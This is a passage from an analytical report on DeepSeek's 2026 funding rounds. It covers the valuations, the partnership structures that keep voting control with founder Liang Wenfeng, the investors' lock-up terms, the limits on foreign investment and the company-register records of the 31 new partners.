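| Liang's reported contribution | −20.00 |
| Implied pre-money valuation | 300.00 |

Neither DeepSeek nor its investors have published a pre-money valuation, so the figure of 300 billion yuan is an inference. It is plausible because negotiators tend to agree on round numbers, and unrelated figures would be unlikely to produce exactly 300 billion. But the public records alone give 320 billion, which is nearly as round, and the result is 300 billion only if Liang's reported 20 billion is also subtracted. The investors could have agreed on 320 billion with his money already included.

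Reports from May slightly support the lower figure. On 6 May the Financial Times put the valuation at about $45 billion, close to 300 billion yuan (about $44 billion). If that was the value before the investment, the price may have been largely settled about six weeks before the round closed, and the later increase to more than $50 billion would mostly reflect the new money.

### DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals

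Several reports in June called DeepSeek China's most valuable AI start-up, including Levi Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026) and, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 完成首輪融資，估值在中國 AI 新創企業中最高* (2026), a report in The Wall Street Journal. Jiang's figures for the listed rivals Zhipu and MiniMax, and for the privately held Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, show where the claim holds.

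| Company | Value in June 2026 | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $95 billion | Stock market value, 17 June |
| DeepSeek | $52 billion | Price in the June round |
| Moonshot AI | $30 billion | Private valuation |
| MiniMax | $17.7 billion | Stock market value, 17 June |

DeepSeek was the most valuable of the private companies here, far ahead of Moonshot, but Zhipu, which is listed, was worth almost twice as much as DeepSeek. Jiang's description, "one of China's most valuable AI start-ups", is accurate whether or not listed companies are counted. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent also develop large models and are worth much more than any of the four, but most of their value comes from other businesses.

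The gap between DeepSeek's and Zhipu's valuations had opened quickly. Zhipu's shares had risen by more than 80% since early May, while DeepSeek's investors seem to have kept to a price close to the one under discussion then. DeepSeek's new investors had also agreed to a lock-up, and buyers normally expect to pay less for shares they can't sell, so the $52 billion may understate what DeepSeek would have been worth on the stock market that June.

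## How the June deal left control with the founder

Outside investors paid about 31 billion yuan in June for 8.8% of DeepSeek, but only one of them, the National AI Fund, received a vote. The others invested through a limited partnership that Liang controls, so he votes their shares as well as his own.

### From Tencent's money to Liang's vote

Tencent, the largest outside investor, is a convenient example.

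1. Tencent paid about 10 billion yuan into Hangzhou Chengli, the holding partnership for the June round, and became a limited partner with about a third of it.
2. Chengli invested in DeepSeek. The company register therefore lists Chengli as the shareholder, with 8.52%, and doesn't list Tencent.
3. Chengli's general partner, a company called Hangzhou Chengce, acts for it at DeepSeek's shareholder meetings.
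4. Liang owns 99% of Chengce, as Liu found in the register, so he decides how it votes.

Profits would be split differently from control. If DeepSeek paid a dividend of 1 billion yuan, Chengli would receive 85.2 million, and Tencent's third of that would be about 28 million, assuming the partners share profits in proportion to their investments. Chengce, the general partner, would get almost nothing, because the investors' shares of Chengli that Ao reported add up to nearly 100%.

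The gap between money and votes is clearest in Hangzhou Chengyan, the holding partnership for the second round. Chengce manages this partnership too, and through it controls the votes of about 17% of DeepSeek. When the investors joined in November, Chengce's share of the partnership's capital fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%, according to Zhidongxi's (智东西) *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The registered capital rose from 6,000 yuan to about 3.44 billion at the same time. Both percentages are consistent with Chengce's contribution staying at 5,000 yuan, or about $700.

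### What a limited partner may do

This division is normal for a limited partnership. Under the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Partnerships*, a general partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts, while a limited partner can lose only what it has agreed to contribute. In return, Article 68 bars limited partners from running the partnership's affairs or representing it to outsiders. These affairs include voting the partnership's shares in DeepSeek.

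Unlimited liability probably poses little risk to Liang. A partnership that only holds shares has few ways to run up debts, and because Chengce is a limited company, its creditors can't normally reach its owner's personal wealth. The law bars listed companies and wholly state-owned ones from serving as general partner, so CATL, for example, could not have run Chengli itself, though a subsidiary might have.

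Limited partners do have some rights. They may make suggestions about the business, help choose the auditor and read the partnership's audited accounts. They may also sue a partner that harms their interests. If the general partner fails to enforce the partnership's rights, a limited partner may go to court on the partnership's behalf. So Tencent has some recourse against Chengce, but only as a partner in Chengli. Tencent isn't a shareholder of DeepSeek, so it has no such rights in that company.

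This most affects what investors can learn about DeepSeek. Chengli's accounts would list a block of DeepSeek shares but show almost nothing about DeepSeek's sales, costs or chips, so an investor that wants those figures needs a separate promise to receive them.

Whether the investors could replace Chengce depends mainly on their partnership agreement, which is not public. Unless it sets other terms, the law allows a partner to be expelled only if all the others agree and there is a serious reason, such as gross negligence that has caused losses.

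### The reported terms

Most of what is known about the terms comes from The Information, which in mid-June cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal. TMTPost summarised the terms from foreign press reports.

| | Investors in Hangzhou Chengli | National AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Type of holding | Through the partnership | Direct |
| Votes in DeepSeek | None | Yes |
| Lock-up | Five years | None |
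| DeepSeek's financial information | Preferential access | Not reported |
| Later funding rounds | Priority | Not reported |

Liang's team also checked who was backing each participating fund, and the investors reportedly promised not to hire DeepSeek's staff. The register confirms the first row of the table, and the partnership law makes the second very likely. The other rows come from unnamed sources.

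The lock-up has to come from a contract because the law lets limited partners leave. Under Article 73, in the translation carried by China Daily (2015), a limited partner may transfer its share to an outsider after giving the other partners 30 days' notice, as long as it follows the partnership agreement. The agreement can therefore rule out sales for five years, until about June 2031, well after the stock market listing that DeepSeek is reportedly preparing. Under Article 74, a court may still seize a partner's share to pay its creditors, but the buyer would remain a limited partner without a vote.

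Priority in later rounds proved useful within months. All four investment firms from the June round (IDG, Monolith, Loyal Valley and Shixiang) also took part in the second, and a person close to the deal told the STAR Market Daily that earlier investors received their allocations first, as Yang Xiaoxiao 杨小小 reported in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). The value of the access to financial information is less clear. Yang also reports that participants in the second round could obtain little material about DeepSeek, so even preferential access may be of little use.

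### The National AI Fund's vote

The National AI Fund got a vote in the June round and Tencent did not, although the fund put in only about 1 billion yuan, a tenth of Tencent's contribution. The largest shareholder, Ningbo Cheng'en, is an older partnership that held 66% of DeepSeek before the round, according to Liu's report in April. Liang held about 84% of the partnership.

| Direct shareholder | Stake after the June round | Who decides its vote |
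|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 60.19% | Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng | 31.01% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengli | 8.52% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| National AI Fund | 0.28% | The fund |

If Liang controls Ningbo Cheng'en, as his large share of it suggests, he commanded 99.72% of the votes, and the fund could not win any vote against him. In a Chinese limited company, ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes, and blocking the most important ones takes more than a third, a threshold DIGITIMES noted when Liang raised his direct stake. The fund would need about 120 times its holding to block those decisions, and about 36 times its holding to call a special shareholders' meeting, which takes 10%.

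Being a direct shareholder is probably worth more to the fund than the vote. Chinese company law lets even the smallest shareholder of a limited company read the minutes of shareholder meetings and the financial reports, and ask to see the account books. A shareholder may also ask a court to cancel a decision that was made improperly. Since 2024, a shareholder has also been able to demand that the company buy its shares at a reasonable price if the controlling shareholder has abused its position and caused serious harm. In Chengli's case, the partnership holds these rights, and Liang decides whether it uses them against him.

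The fund is also free to sell its shares, but in a limited company the other shareholders normally have the right to buy them first on the same terms. Liang could use that right to keep out a new shareholder he disliked.

A small state holding can bring influence if it comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and received one of its three board seats. No report describes a similar arrangement at DeepSeek. The Chinese government can also influence a company in Hangzhou through regulation, whether or not it owns shares.

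None of the reports explains why the fund was treated differently. It may have been unable to accept the partnership. Yang reports that a state investor stayed out of the second round because its own requirements ruled out joining such a structure. Not all state money is restricted in this way, since China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-controlled, joined the second partnership. Alternatively, the fund may have had more bargaining power. The only outsider with a vote is a state fund, which is odd given Liang's reported wariness of investors linked to the government.

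### What Liang gained

Liang didn't need to lead the round to keep control of DeepSeek, though Jiang reported that his decision to lead it with his own money would ensure that he still steered the company. Outsiders bought only 8.8% of DeepSeek, so Liang would have had more than 90% of the votes even if they had all held ordinary voting shares. The 20 billion yuan he reportedly contributed gave him no extra votes, and if outsiders had supplied it instead, they would still have held less than 15% of the company.

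The founder's control doesn't depend on holding a formal office. DeepSeek's legal representative, the person who signs for a Chinese company, is Pei Tian, according to 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026). But a shareholder with this many votes can normally decide who sits on the board and, through the board, who holds posts like this one.

The partnership is more useful against other kinds of influence. Investors in a start-up often bargain for a board seat, or for a contractual veto over matters such as a new funding round or a sale of the company. With a veto, even an investor with a 3% stake can block a decision that all the others support. No report mentions a board seat or a veto for any investor in DeepSeek. Investors could have negotiated such rights separately, but joining as limited partners put them in a weak bargaining position. By the second round, investors who sought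 better terms through their fund managers were told there was essentially no room for negotiation, according to Yang's source.

The structure also controls who can become an owner. The June investors can't sell for five years, and when the lock-up ends, their shares will still belong to one partnership that Liang manages. If Tencent, NetEase and the others were direct shareholders without a lock-up, any of them could look for a buyer when the valuation rose, perhaps a competitor or an investor who wanted a quick return, and DeepSeek would have to deal with each sale.

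Its greatest value lies in future rounds. Suppose that DeepSeek had sold ordinary voting shares in June, and that it then held three more rounds, each for a fifth of the company, in which Liang bought nothing:

| | Votes Liang controls if investors vote | Votes Liang controls if they use partnerships like Chengli |
|---|---|---|
| After the June round | 91.2% | 99.7% |
| One more round | 73.0% | 99.8% |
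| Two more rounds | 58.4% | 99.8% |
| Three more rounds | 46.7% | 99.9% |

With ordinary shares, he would lose the power to change the articles on his own after the second of these extra rounds, and his majority after the third. With partnerships, his share of the votes would rise slowly, because each round would dilute the National AI Fund. The actual second round used the same separation of money and votes, as Guo Wenqing 郭文青 reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). It reduced Liang's own stake to about 67%, according to IT Home's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026).

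Chengli also restores the veto over major decisions that Liang secured in April with his direct stake of 34%. The June round diluted that stake to 31%, which would be too little to block those decisions if he lost control of Ningbo Cheng'en. He votes another 8.52% through Chengli, which brings him to 39.5%, enough for a veto without Ningbo Cheng'en.

DeepSeek could have achieved a similar result without a partnership, because Chinese law lets a limited company's articles give some owners more votes than their stakes would otherwise carry. But nine or more outside investors would then have been direct shareholders, each with the right to see the company's books.

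### The argument over founder control

TMTPost connects the terms with Liang's plans to pursue AGI, keep publishing DeepSeek's models and put research before profit. Investors who accept a five-year lock-up are less likely to want a quick sale. AGI research is hard to defend to an impatient shareholder because nobody can say when it will make money, and publishing the models may be even harder to defend. An investor could reasonably want the best model kept closed, but without votes could only try to persuade Liang.

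Liang could have outvoted such an investor anyway for at least another round or two, so the long research horizon is a better argument for the lock-up than for non-voting shares. The case for non-voting shares depends on how much more money DeepSeek will need, and Liang had reportedly told investors that 50 billion yuan was not enough. If he expected to sell shares repeatedly, it made sense to settle control in the first round, when he had the most votes and investors were competing for places.

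There is also a commercial argument for the design. Several of DeepSeek's investors are its customers, competitors or possible suppliers. Tencent develops its own models but was among the first companies to put DeepSeek's into a chatbot, Yuanbao, in February 2025. CATL wants to sell power equipment to data centres. If Tencent had a say in DeepSeek's decisions, other internet companies might hesitate to build products on DeepSeek's models. Without a vote, Tencent can share in the profits while DeepSeek stays independent of it. I think this is the more convincing argument because it applies even if Liang's research plans change.

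However, none of DeepSeek's other owners can overrule Liang if he makes a mistake. In July, DeepSeek reportedly told backers that it was pausing its second round after online posts about his remarks went viral (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). The pause did little lasting harm, because the round went ahead and grew. But it shows how much the company's financing could depend on one person's reaction to a leak.

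A more ordinary risk is that DeepSeek could overpay High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, with which it has shared computers. When one person controls both sides of a deal, other shareholders usually want someone independent to check the price, but the investors in Chengli have no vote with which to insist on this. For now, Liang has little reason to favour High-Flyer. He owned about 82% of DeepSeek after the June round, so if it overpaid High-Flyer by 100 yuan, he would lose 82 yuan through DeepSeek and gain at most 100 through High-Flyer, a net gain of at most 18. If his stake fell to 67%, he could gain up to 33. The partnerships let his stake fall without reducing his control, and as it falls, investors have less protection against such deals.

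Staff could still restrain Liang by leaving, which he regards as a serious risk, and investors could do so by refusing to fund the next round. But the promise not to hire his employees rules out some of their best alternative employers, and in the autumn investors accepted the same lack of votes at a much higher valuation.

The two leading American laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, have both tried to give someone other than the chief executive a formal say. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, a trust can elect a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the vote, so Anthropic's public shareholders will have almost as little power as DeepSeek's investors. But control at Anthropic is divided between the trust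 and a group of founders, and the founders lose their part if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors when the business restructured in October 2025.

No comparable body or expiry date appears in the accounts of DeepSeek's deal. Liang is 41. If he died, his heirs would normally inherit his shares in Chengce under Chinese law, unless Chengce's articles provide otherwise. They would then control the votes of investors who had backed him for his judgement about research.

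The American arrangements may be weaker than they look. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board that can remove a chief executive only when employees and investors agree is a weak check. Still, the dismissal forced the directors and Altman to argue over who should run the company, and nobody at DeepSeek has the standing to start that argument. Liang's control affects more than the investors' money, because his stated aim is AGI and he would decide whether to publish such a system if DeepSeek built one.

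The lock-up may prove the harder term for the investors. Five years is a large part of the time a venture fund has before it must repay its clients. An investor that wanted to earn 10% a year would need its stake to be worth about 61% more by June 2031, and couldn't sell earlier if DeepSeek fell behind. The four investment firms invested again in the second round, which suggests that they didn't regret signing. But the valuation had risen in the four months between the rounds, and the lock-up won't be tested until some of the investors want to sell.

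## July to October 2026: the second round doubles in size

DeepSeek was looking for more money within a month of closing the June round. On 15 July the South China Morning Post reported that the company was discussing a new investment at a pre-money valuation of about $70 billion, or 474 billion yuan (Jiang, 2026, *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round*). At that price a new investor would have paid 35% more per share than the June investors. One source said the talks were preliminary and the valuation could change. By the end of October investors had agreed to put in about 105.5 billion yuan, twice the target the press had reported in August.

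### Four months of reports

The first report of the round's size also revealed that DeepSeek had paused it. In late July the company was seeking at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation that could exceed 480 billion, according to China Money Network's summary of a Bloomberg report, *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026). DeepSeek then put off signing the agreements and told some investors by word of mouth that the deal was on hold and might resume. Bloomberg could not establish whether it had told all of them. The viral posts that had annoyed Liang were about DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's lag in AI, according to *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both subjects are delicate in China, where the government wants companies to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones.

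The pause lasted less than two weeks. On 5 August people involved in the deal told the magazine Caijing that DeepSeek had restarted the round. It now wanted 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion and planned to sign in late August, according to Yang Liang 杨亮's *报道称DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元* (2026). The same article gives Liang Wenfeng's anger about the leak as one reason for the pause and mentions no others. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026) reported that neither the terms nor the timing was final.

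The deal was not done by late August, and DeepSeek was still completing it on 24 September, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. At that autumn's exchange rate, $7.5 billion was about 50 billion yuan, so the target had not changed since August.

Less than two weeks later, on 6 October, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan and that the total could approach 100 billion based on signed term sheets, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026). A term sheet is a short document that sets out the price and main conditions of an investment. Most of its provisions usually aren't binding, so an investor can still withdraw or change the amount before the final contract.

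On 22 October several outlets put the total at about 100 billion yuan but disagreed on whether the round was over. The Information reported that DeepSeek had completed it, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026). China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) cited two Reuters sources who expected it to close within days and said the terms could still change. The Shanghai Securities News also reported that an agreement was expected in the coming days, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The outlets may only be defining completion differently, since it can mean that investors have agreed on terms, signed or paid.

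The final figure, 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, came out on 30 October in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which drew on details the site had obtained. Chinese outlets summarised the details the same day. DeepSeek had still revealed none on 20 November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), although the new investors were already in the company register.

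| Date (2026) | Outlet | Size of the round | Valuation | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | South China Morning Post | – | About $70 billion, pre-money | The valuation |
| 25 July | Bloomberg | At least 10 billion yuan | More than 480 billion yuan | Whether the round would resume |
| 5 August | Caijing | 50 billion yuan | About 500 billion yuan, pre-money | Terms and timing |
| 24 September | The Information | $7.5 billion (about 50 billion yuan) | – | Completion |
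| 6 October | Bloomberg | At least 80 billion yuan | – | Final amount and details |
| 22 October | Reuters | About 100 billion yuan | – | Closing date and terms |
| 30 October | The Information | 105.5 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan | Entry in the company register |

These are successive sizes of one round, so adding them together would count the same money several times. According to China Daily, Bloomberg described DeepSeek as raising its target at least twice, from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion. The price also stayed nearly the same from August onwards, whereas a separate second deal would probably have had its own price. If the final valuation of 615.5 billion yuan includes the new money, the pre-money valuation was exactly 510 billion, 2% above Caijing's figure. The 10 billion yuan of late July is harder to place because it was a minimum, and DeepSeek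 may already have hoped for much more.

### Why DeepSeek returned so soon

One of Jiang's sources said that DeepSeek had limited the June round to a few selected backers, which left others still wanting to invest. This explains why investors were available in July, but DeepSeek could have ignored them, because it had just received about 51 billion yuan and its running costs were then about 170 million a month.

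A better explanation is that Liang had never thought the June money would be enough. He had reportedly told investors in May that 50 billion yuan would not pay for a model as large as the biggest American ones. The cost of catching up was also likely to rise. An analyst cited by Global Times believed that DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5–8 trillion in 2027. Costs don't rise in strict proportion to parameters, because many models use only a fraction of them at a time, but spending on compute could still multiply.

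Rising chip prices were one reason DeepSeek doubled the round partway through, according to The Information. Two people familiar with the matter told the publication that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million over the four months of the round, Zhidongxi reported. The higher price was more than five times what a similar server cost in most countries. US export restrictions and a worldwide shortage of memory chips limited supply.

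The rise in server prices can explain only part of the doubling. At 15 million yuan each, 50 billion yuan would buy about 3,300 of these servers, and at 19 million each, the same number would cost about 63 billion. Even if DeepSeek had planned to spend the whole 50 billion on Nvidia servers, the price rise would account for about 13 billion of the extra 55.5 billion, or roughly a quarter. The true share is probably smaller, because DeepSeek also had other plans for the money, including staff and Chinese chips. DeepSeek must have raised the rest because it had a larger plan or wanted to hold more cash.

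There is some evidence for the wish to hold cash. DeepSeek was also preparing for the possibility that an AI bubble would burst, according to The Information's account. A company that expects its valuation to fall has good reason to sell shares early. Suppose that DeepSeek had stopped at 50 billion yuan and needed the other 55.5 billion a year later:

| | Share of DeepSeek sold in total |
|---|---|
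| Raises all 105.5 billion yuan in October 2026 | 17% |
| Raises 50 billion, then the rest after its valuation halves | 24% |
| Raises 50 billion, then the rest after its valuation doubles | 13% |

Waiting would have left the existing owners with about 4 percentage points more of the company if the valuation had doubled, and about 7 less if it had halved. This comparison also assumes that investors would still buy after a crash, but after a severe one DeepSeek might have been unable to raise the money at any acceptable price. Liang's voting power was not at risk in either case, because investors in the second round also joined through a partnership he controls. The main drawback of selling early was therefore a smaller share of future profits.

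### Strong demand in a weak market

The share prices of DeepSeek's two listed rivals, Zhipu and MiniMax, gave it reason to worry. Both had fallen a long way from their peaks, partly because early investors could sell once their lock-ups ended, Zhidongxi reported. Both companies had listed in Hong Kong in January, so any six-month lock-up would have ended in July, just as DeepSeek began its second round. When a lock-up ends, many more shares can be sold at once, which can push down the price even if the business is doing well.

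But this can't fully explain MiniMax's fall, because its value had already dropped by more than half between late April and mid-June, before a six-month lock-up would have ended. Investors had evidently become less optimistic about at least one Chinese AI laboratory. Yet they offered DeepSeek twice as much money at slightly more than the August price, when one might have expected them to demand a lower price.

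One reason is that DeepSeek had better news for investors than in the spring. Its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by September, and Liang told investors that price increases had not driven customers away, according to China Daily. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) reports that demand for the shares also surged after DeepSeek released its latest model, but doesn't name the model.

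Many investors also had motives that did not depend on the share price. Most industrial investors cared more about working with DeepSeek, according to the STAR Market Daily's Yang Xiaoxiao, and some of the internet platforms that joined the round expected to do business with it. For a phone maker or a telecoms company, a stake can be worth a high price if it brings a supply contract or early access to a new model. Many investors cited support for Chinese models as one of their reasons.

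Financial investors were more cautious. Yang Xiaoxiao reported that some prospective buyers factored taxes and other costs into their expected returns and decided to wait. So the price was not obviously cheap, and the investors whose demand DeepSeek could not meet disagreed about what the shares were worth.

DeepSeek's own choices contributed to the shortage of shares. When investors want more shares than a company has planned to sell, it can raise the price until some drop out, sell more shares, or turn investors away. DeepSeek hardly raised the price, but it doubled the amount on sale and still rejected some applicants. A higher price would have left Liang and his staff with a larger share of the company for the same money. But it would also have favoured the highest bidders, and Liang seems to have cared a lot about who his investors were.

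The prospect of an early listing may also have made the terms easier to accept. According to Zhidongxi's summary of The Information, the five-year lock-up from the June round applies unless DeepSeek lists sooner. Other accounts mention only the five years. If the summary is right, the June investors might be able to sell before 2031, though they would still face whatever lock-up the stock exchange imposes on existing shareholders after a listing. No report gives the lock-up for the second round.

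### How DeepSeek chose its investors

In the June round, Liang picked the investors himself, and his team checked who was behind each fund, which was manageable with only nine outsiders.

The second round had about three times as many investors as the first. Most of what is known about how they were chosen comes from unnamed people who spoke to the STAR Market Daily. June investors had priority, which left less for everyone else and rewarded them for accepting DeepSeek's terms before there was much evidence that other investors would follow.

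New investors had to submit names for approval. When a fund manager wanted to invest a client's money, DeepSeek examined the client as well as the manager. It rejected at least one client that several fund managers had been competing for, according to Yang Xiaoxiao, whose article doesn't identify the client or give the reason. A company preparing to list has reason to make such checks, because Chinese regulators ask who is ultimately behind its shareholders. A company that fears leaks or wants to keep out competitors would make the same checks, so the rejection is weak evidence of DeepSeek's motives.

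DeepSeek also preferred investors whose businesses could be useful to its own. Some industrial companies that it approved could not join the holding partnership directly. They had to invest in a fund run by an investment firm, which then invested through the partnership. These investors are two steps away from DeepSeek and normally pay the fund manager's fees. The arrangement suits DeepSeek because it has fewer parties to deal with.

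It is unclear how strictly DeepSeek applied this preference. One fund run by Monolith, which put 7.5 billion yuan into the second round, had 13 listed companies among its clients. They included the video site Bilibili and the chip designer MetaX, whose connection to AI is obvious, but also the bubble tea chain Mixue and the mining company Zijin. Mixue might use DeepSeek's models to serve its customers, but so might thousands of other companies. In cases like these, DeepSeek may have mainly checked that the client was acceptable and let the fund manager decide whose money to take.

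DeepSeek could refuse to negotiate terms because other buyers were waiting. Making an exception for one investor would also have encouraged the rest to ask for the same.

Investors also had to commit billions of yuan with little information about the company, although buyers normally study accounts, contracts and technology first. They had to rely on DeepSeek's published models, what Liang told them, and the willingness of Tencent and others to invest. That willingness is weaker evidence than it seems, because thirty investors may know little more than one if each draws confidence from the others and none has seen much of the accounts. Tencent and the other June investors reportedly had better access to financial information, so their decision to invest again is stronger evidence.

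Some investors stayed out, such as the state-owned one whose own rules barred it from the holding structure. Many state-owned institutions have to account for how they use public money, and giving up every vote to a private founder may be hard to justify. But state-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money in the second round, up from 2% in June, according to Zhidongxi. Liang had once been especially wary of investors linked to the government. He may have become less worried once the structure gave them no votes, or he may have needed their money to reach 105.5 billion yuan.

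### Whether foreign money could take part

Foreign investors faced restrictions from both governments. The US rules are the more specific. Since January 2025 the US Treasury has limited American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, according to how much computation they use to train their models:

| Computation used to train a model | Rule for American investors |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations | Must notify the Treasury |
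| More than 10²⁵ operations | May not invest |

DeepSeek had passed the lower threshold by 2024. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

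Training V3 took about 33 times the computation that requires notification and a third of the amount that triggers a ban. A model that took just over three times as much as V3 would put DeepSeek off limits to American investors. Liang was raising money to train much larger models, so an American fund would have found it hard to argue that it did not expect DeepSeek to cross the threshold for a ban.

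A large American investor could not have avoided the problem by buying a stake in DeepSeek through a partnership. The rules exempt a passive American investor in a fund only if the investor commits no more than $2 million or the fund promises not to use the money for a restricted deal. Congress wrote similar restrictions into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations, a deadline that fell after the round.

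These rules apply to Americans and the foreign companies they control, so US law would not have stopped a European or Gulf fund without American managers from investing. Chinese law did not clearly prevent it either. China limits foreign ownership of many online services, generally to half, and reviews foreign investments in important technology on security grounds when they give the investor control. A 1% stake without votes would be far below the ownership limit and give no control. But the government has wide discretion over companies it considers strategic, and DeepSeek could have expected closer scrutiny if it had taken foreign money shortly before applying to list in Shanghai.

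None of the investors named in reports of either round is a foreign company. DeepSeek raised the money in yuan through partnerships registered in China, and Chinese investment firms generally keep their foreign clients' money in separate dollar funds. Some foreign clients might still have invested through a Chinese fund, but DeepSeek would probably have identified any large ones in its checks.

Foreigners can own a small part of DeepSeek indirectly by buying shares in Tencent or CATL, which are both listed in Hong Kong. The Treasury's rules generally exempt publicly traded shares, so even most Americans can buy them. But the shares give investors very little exposure to DeepSeek, because each company's stake is only a small part of its value.

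## November 2026: what the company register shows

DeepSeek's second round was entered in the company register on 17 November 2026, according to a 21st Century Business Herald item relayed by TMTPost. DeepSeek's registered capital rose 21.1%, from 16.447496 million yuan to 19.918707 million. Hangzhou Chengyan, the round's holding partnership, became a shareholder with 17.265% of the company. Chinese newspapers found the change on 19 November in the commercial company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha, and IT Home checked the new capital figure in the official system.

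### What a register entry proves

For a limited company such as DeepSeek, the register lists the shareholders and the registered capital each has subscribed (promised to pay). Companies must register any changes, and outsiders may rely on the entries, so the register is the best public evidence of who owns a private Chinese company.

The register is much weaker evidence of what investors paid. Investors in this round seem to have paid about 30,400 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, but the entry shows only the registered capital. Yicai Global noted that the filing does not give the size of the round. An entry also does not prove that the money has arrived, because shareholders can have up to five years to pay in the capital they subscribed. Lock-ups, vetoes and promises not to hire staff are in private contracts, not in the register.

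Chengyan's own entry lists Tencent's registered contribution to the partnership as 328.9 million yuan, although Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion. The registered amounts are nominal here too. Chengyan holds 3,438,974 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital, and its partners' registered contributions add up to almost exactly 1,000 times that. The difference of about 5,000 yuan matches the contribution of the general partner, Hangzhou Chengce. The investors apparently registered 1,000 yuan in the partnership for every yuan of DeepSeek's capital that it bought. The entry therefore shows each investor's percentage of Chengyan, but not how much each one paid.

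### The 31 new partners

According to Liu, Chengyan was formed in August 2026, the month DeepSeek restarted the round. Its first partners were Liang and Chengce. Chinese law requires a limited partnership to have at least two partners, so Liang was probably included to meet that minimum. He left when the investors joined, but he still decides how Chengyan votes through Chengce.

Yang Xiaoxiao listed the 31 newcomers and their shares. The table's last column assumes that Tencent paid the reported 10 billion yuan and that everyone else paid the same price per share.

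| Group | Partner | Share of Chengyan | Implied payment (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Tencent | 9.57% | 10.0 |
| | Meituan (food delivery) | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| | NetEase (games) | 2.39% | 2.5 |
| | Ctrip (travel booking) | 1.43% | 1.5 |
| | Xiaohongshu (social network) | 0.96% | 1.0 |
| Telecoms | China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| | China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| Chips | Shixi Capital, linked to GigaDevice | 3.35% | 3.5 |
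| | Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 1.7 |
| | GigaDevice (memory chips) | 1.43% | 1.5 |
| Manufacturing | CATL (three funds) | 9.57% | 10.0 |
| | vivo (phones) | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| | Midea (home appliances) | 2.87% | 3.0 |
| | Luxshare (electronics) | 2.77% | 2.9 |
| | Geely (cars) | 0.96% | 1.0 |
| Finance | CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 |
| | Monolith | 7.17% | 7.5 |
| | Fund linked to China Life (insurance) | 4.78% | 5.0 |
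| | Boyu, CPE Yuanfeng, Loyal Valley, Shixiang | 3.35% each | 3.5 each |
| | IDG Capital | 3.32% | 3.5 |
| | Gaorong, Legend Capital | 2.87% each | 3.0 each |
| | CICC, an investment bank (two vehicles) | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| | Hengdian Capital, Hongzhuo Capital | 1.43% each | 1.5 each |

The 31 partners are consistent with press reports of "nearly 30" investors, because CATL invested through three funds and CICC through two. JD.com and the National AI Fund, two of the outside investors from June, don't appear. JD.com could have invested through someone else's fund, and the National AI Fund had held its June stake directly.

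Financial firms hold 47% of Chengyan, manufacturers 19%, internet companies 17%, telecoms companies 11% and chip investors 6%. Finance is more prominent than in June, when about two thirds of the outside money came from operating companies and their affiliates. The difference is partly due to how investors are classified, because some of the financial firms' money comes from industrial companies.

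The chip investors in the register also differ slightly from those in press reports. According to Zhidongxi, The Information had named the memory maker CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, as investors. CXMT is not a partner in Chengyan, but Zhu also founded GigaDevice. If CXMT invested, its money probably came through the Shixi fund.

### The valuation implied by the register

One reported payment is enough to turn these percentages into a valuation, provided that all the investors paid the same price. Tencent's is the most widely reported:

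10 billion yuan ÷ 9.5653% = 104.5 billion yuan invested through Chengyan

104.5 billion yuan ÷ 17.265% = 605.5 billion yuan for the whole of DeepSeek

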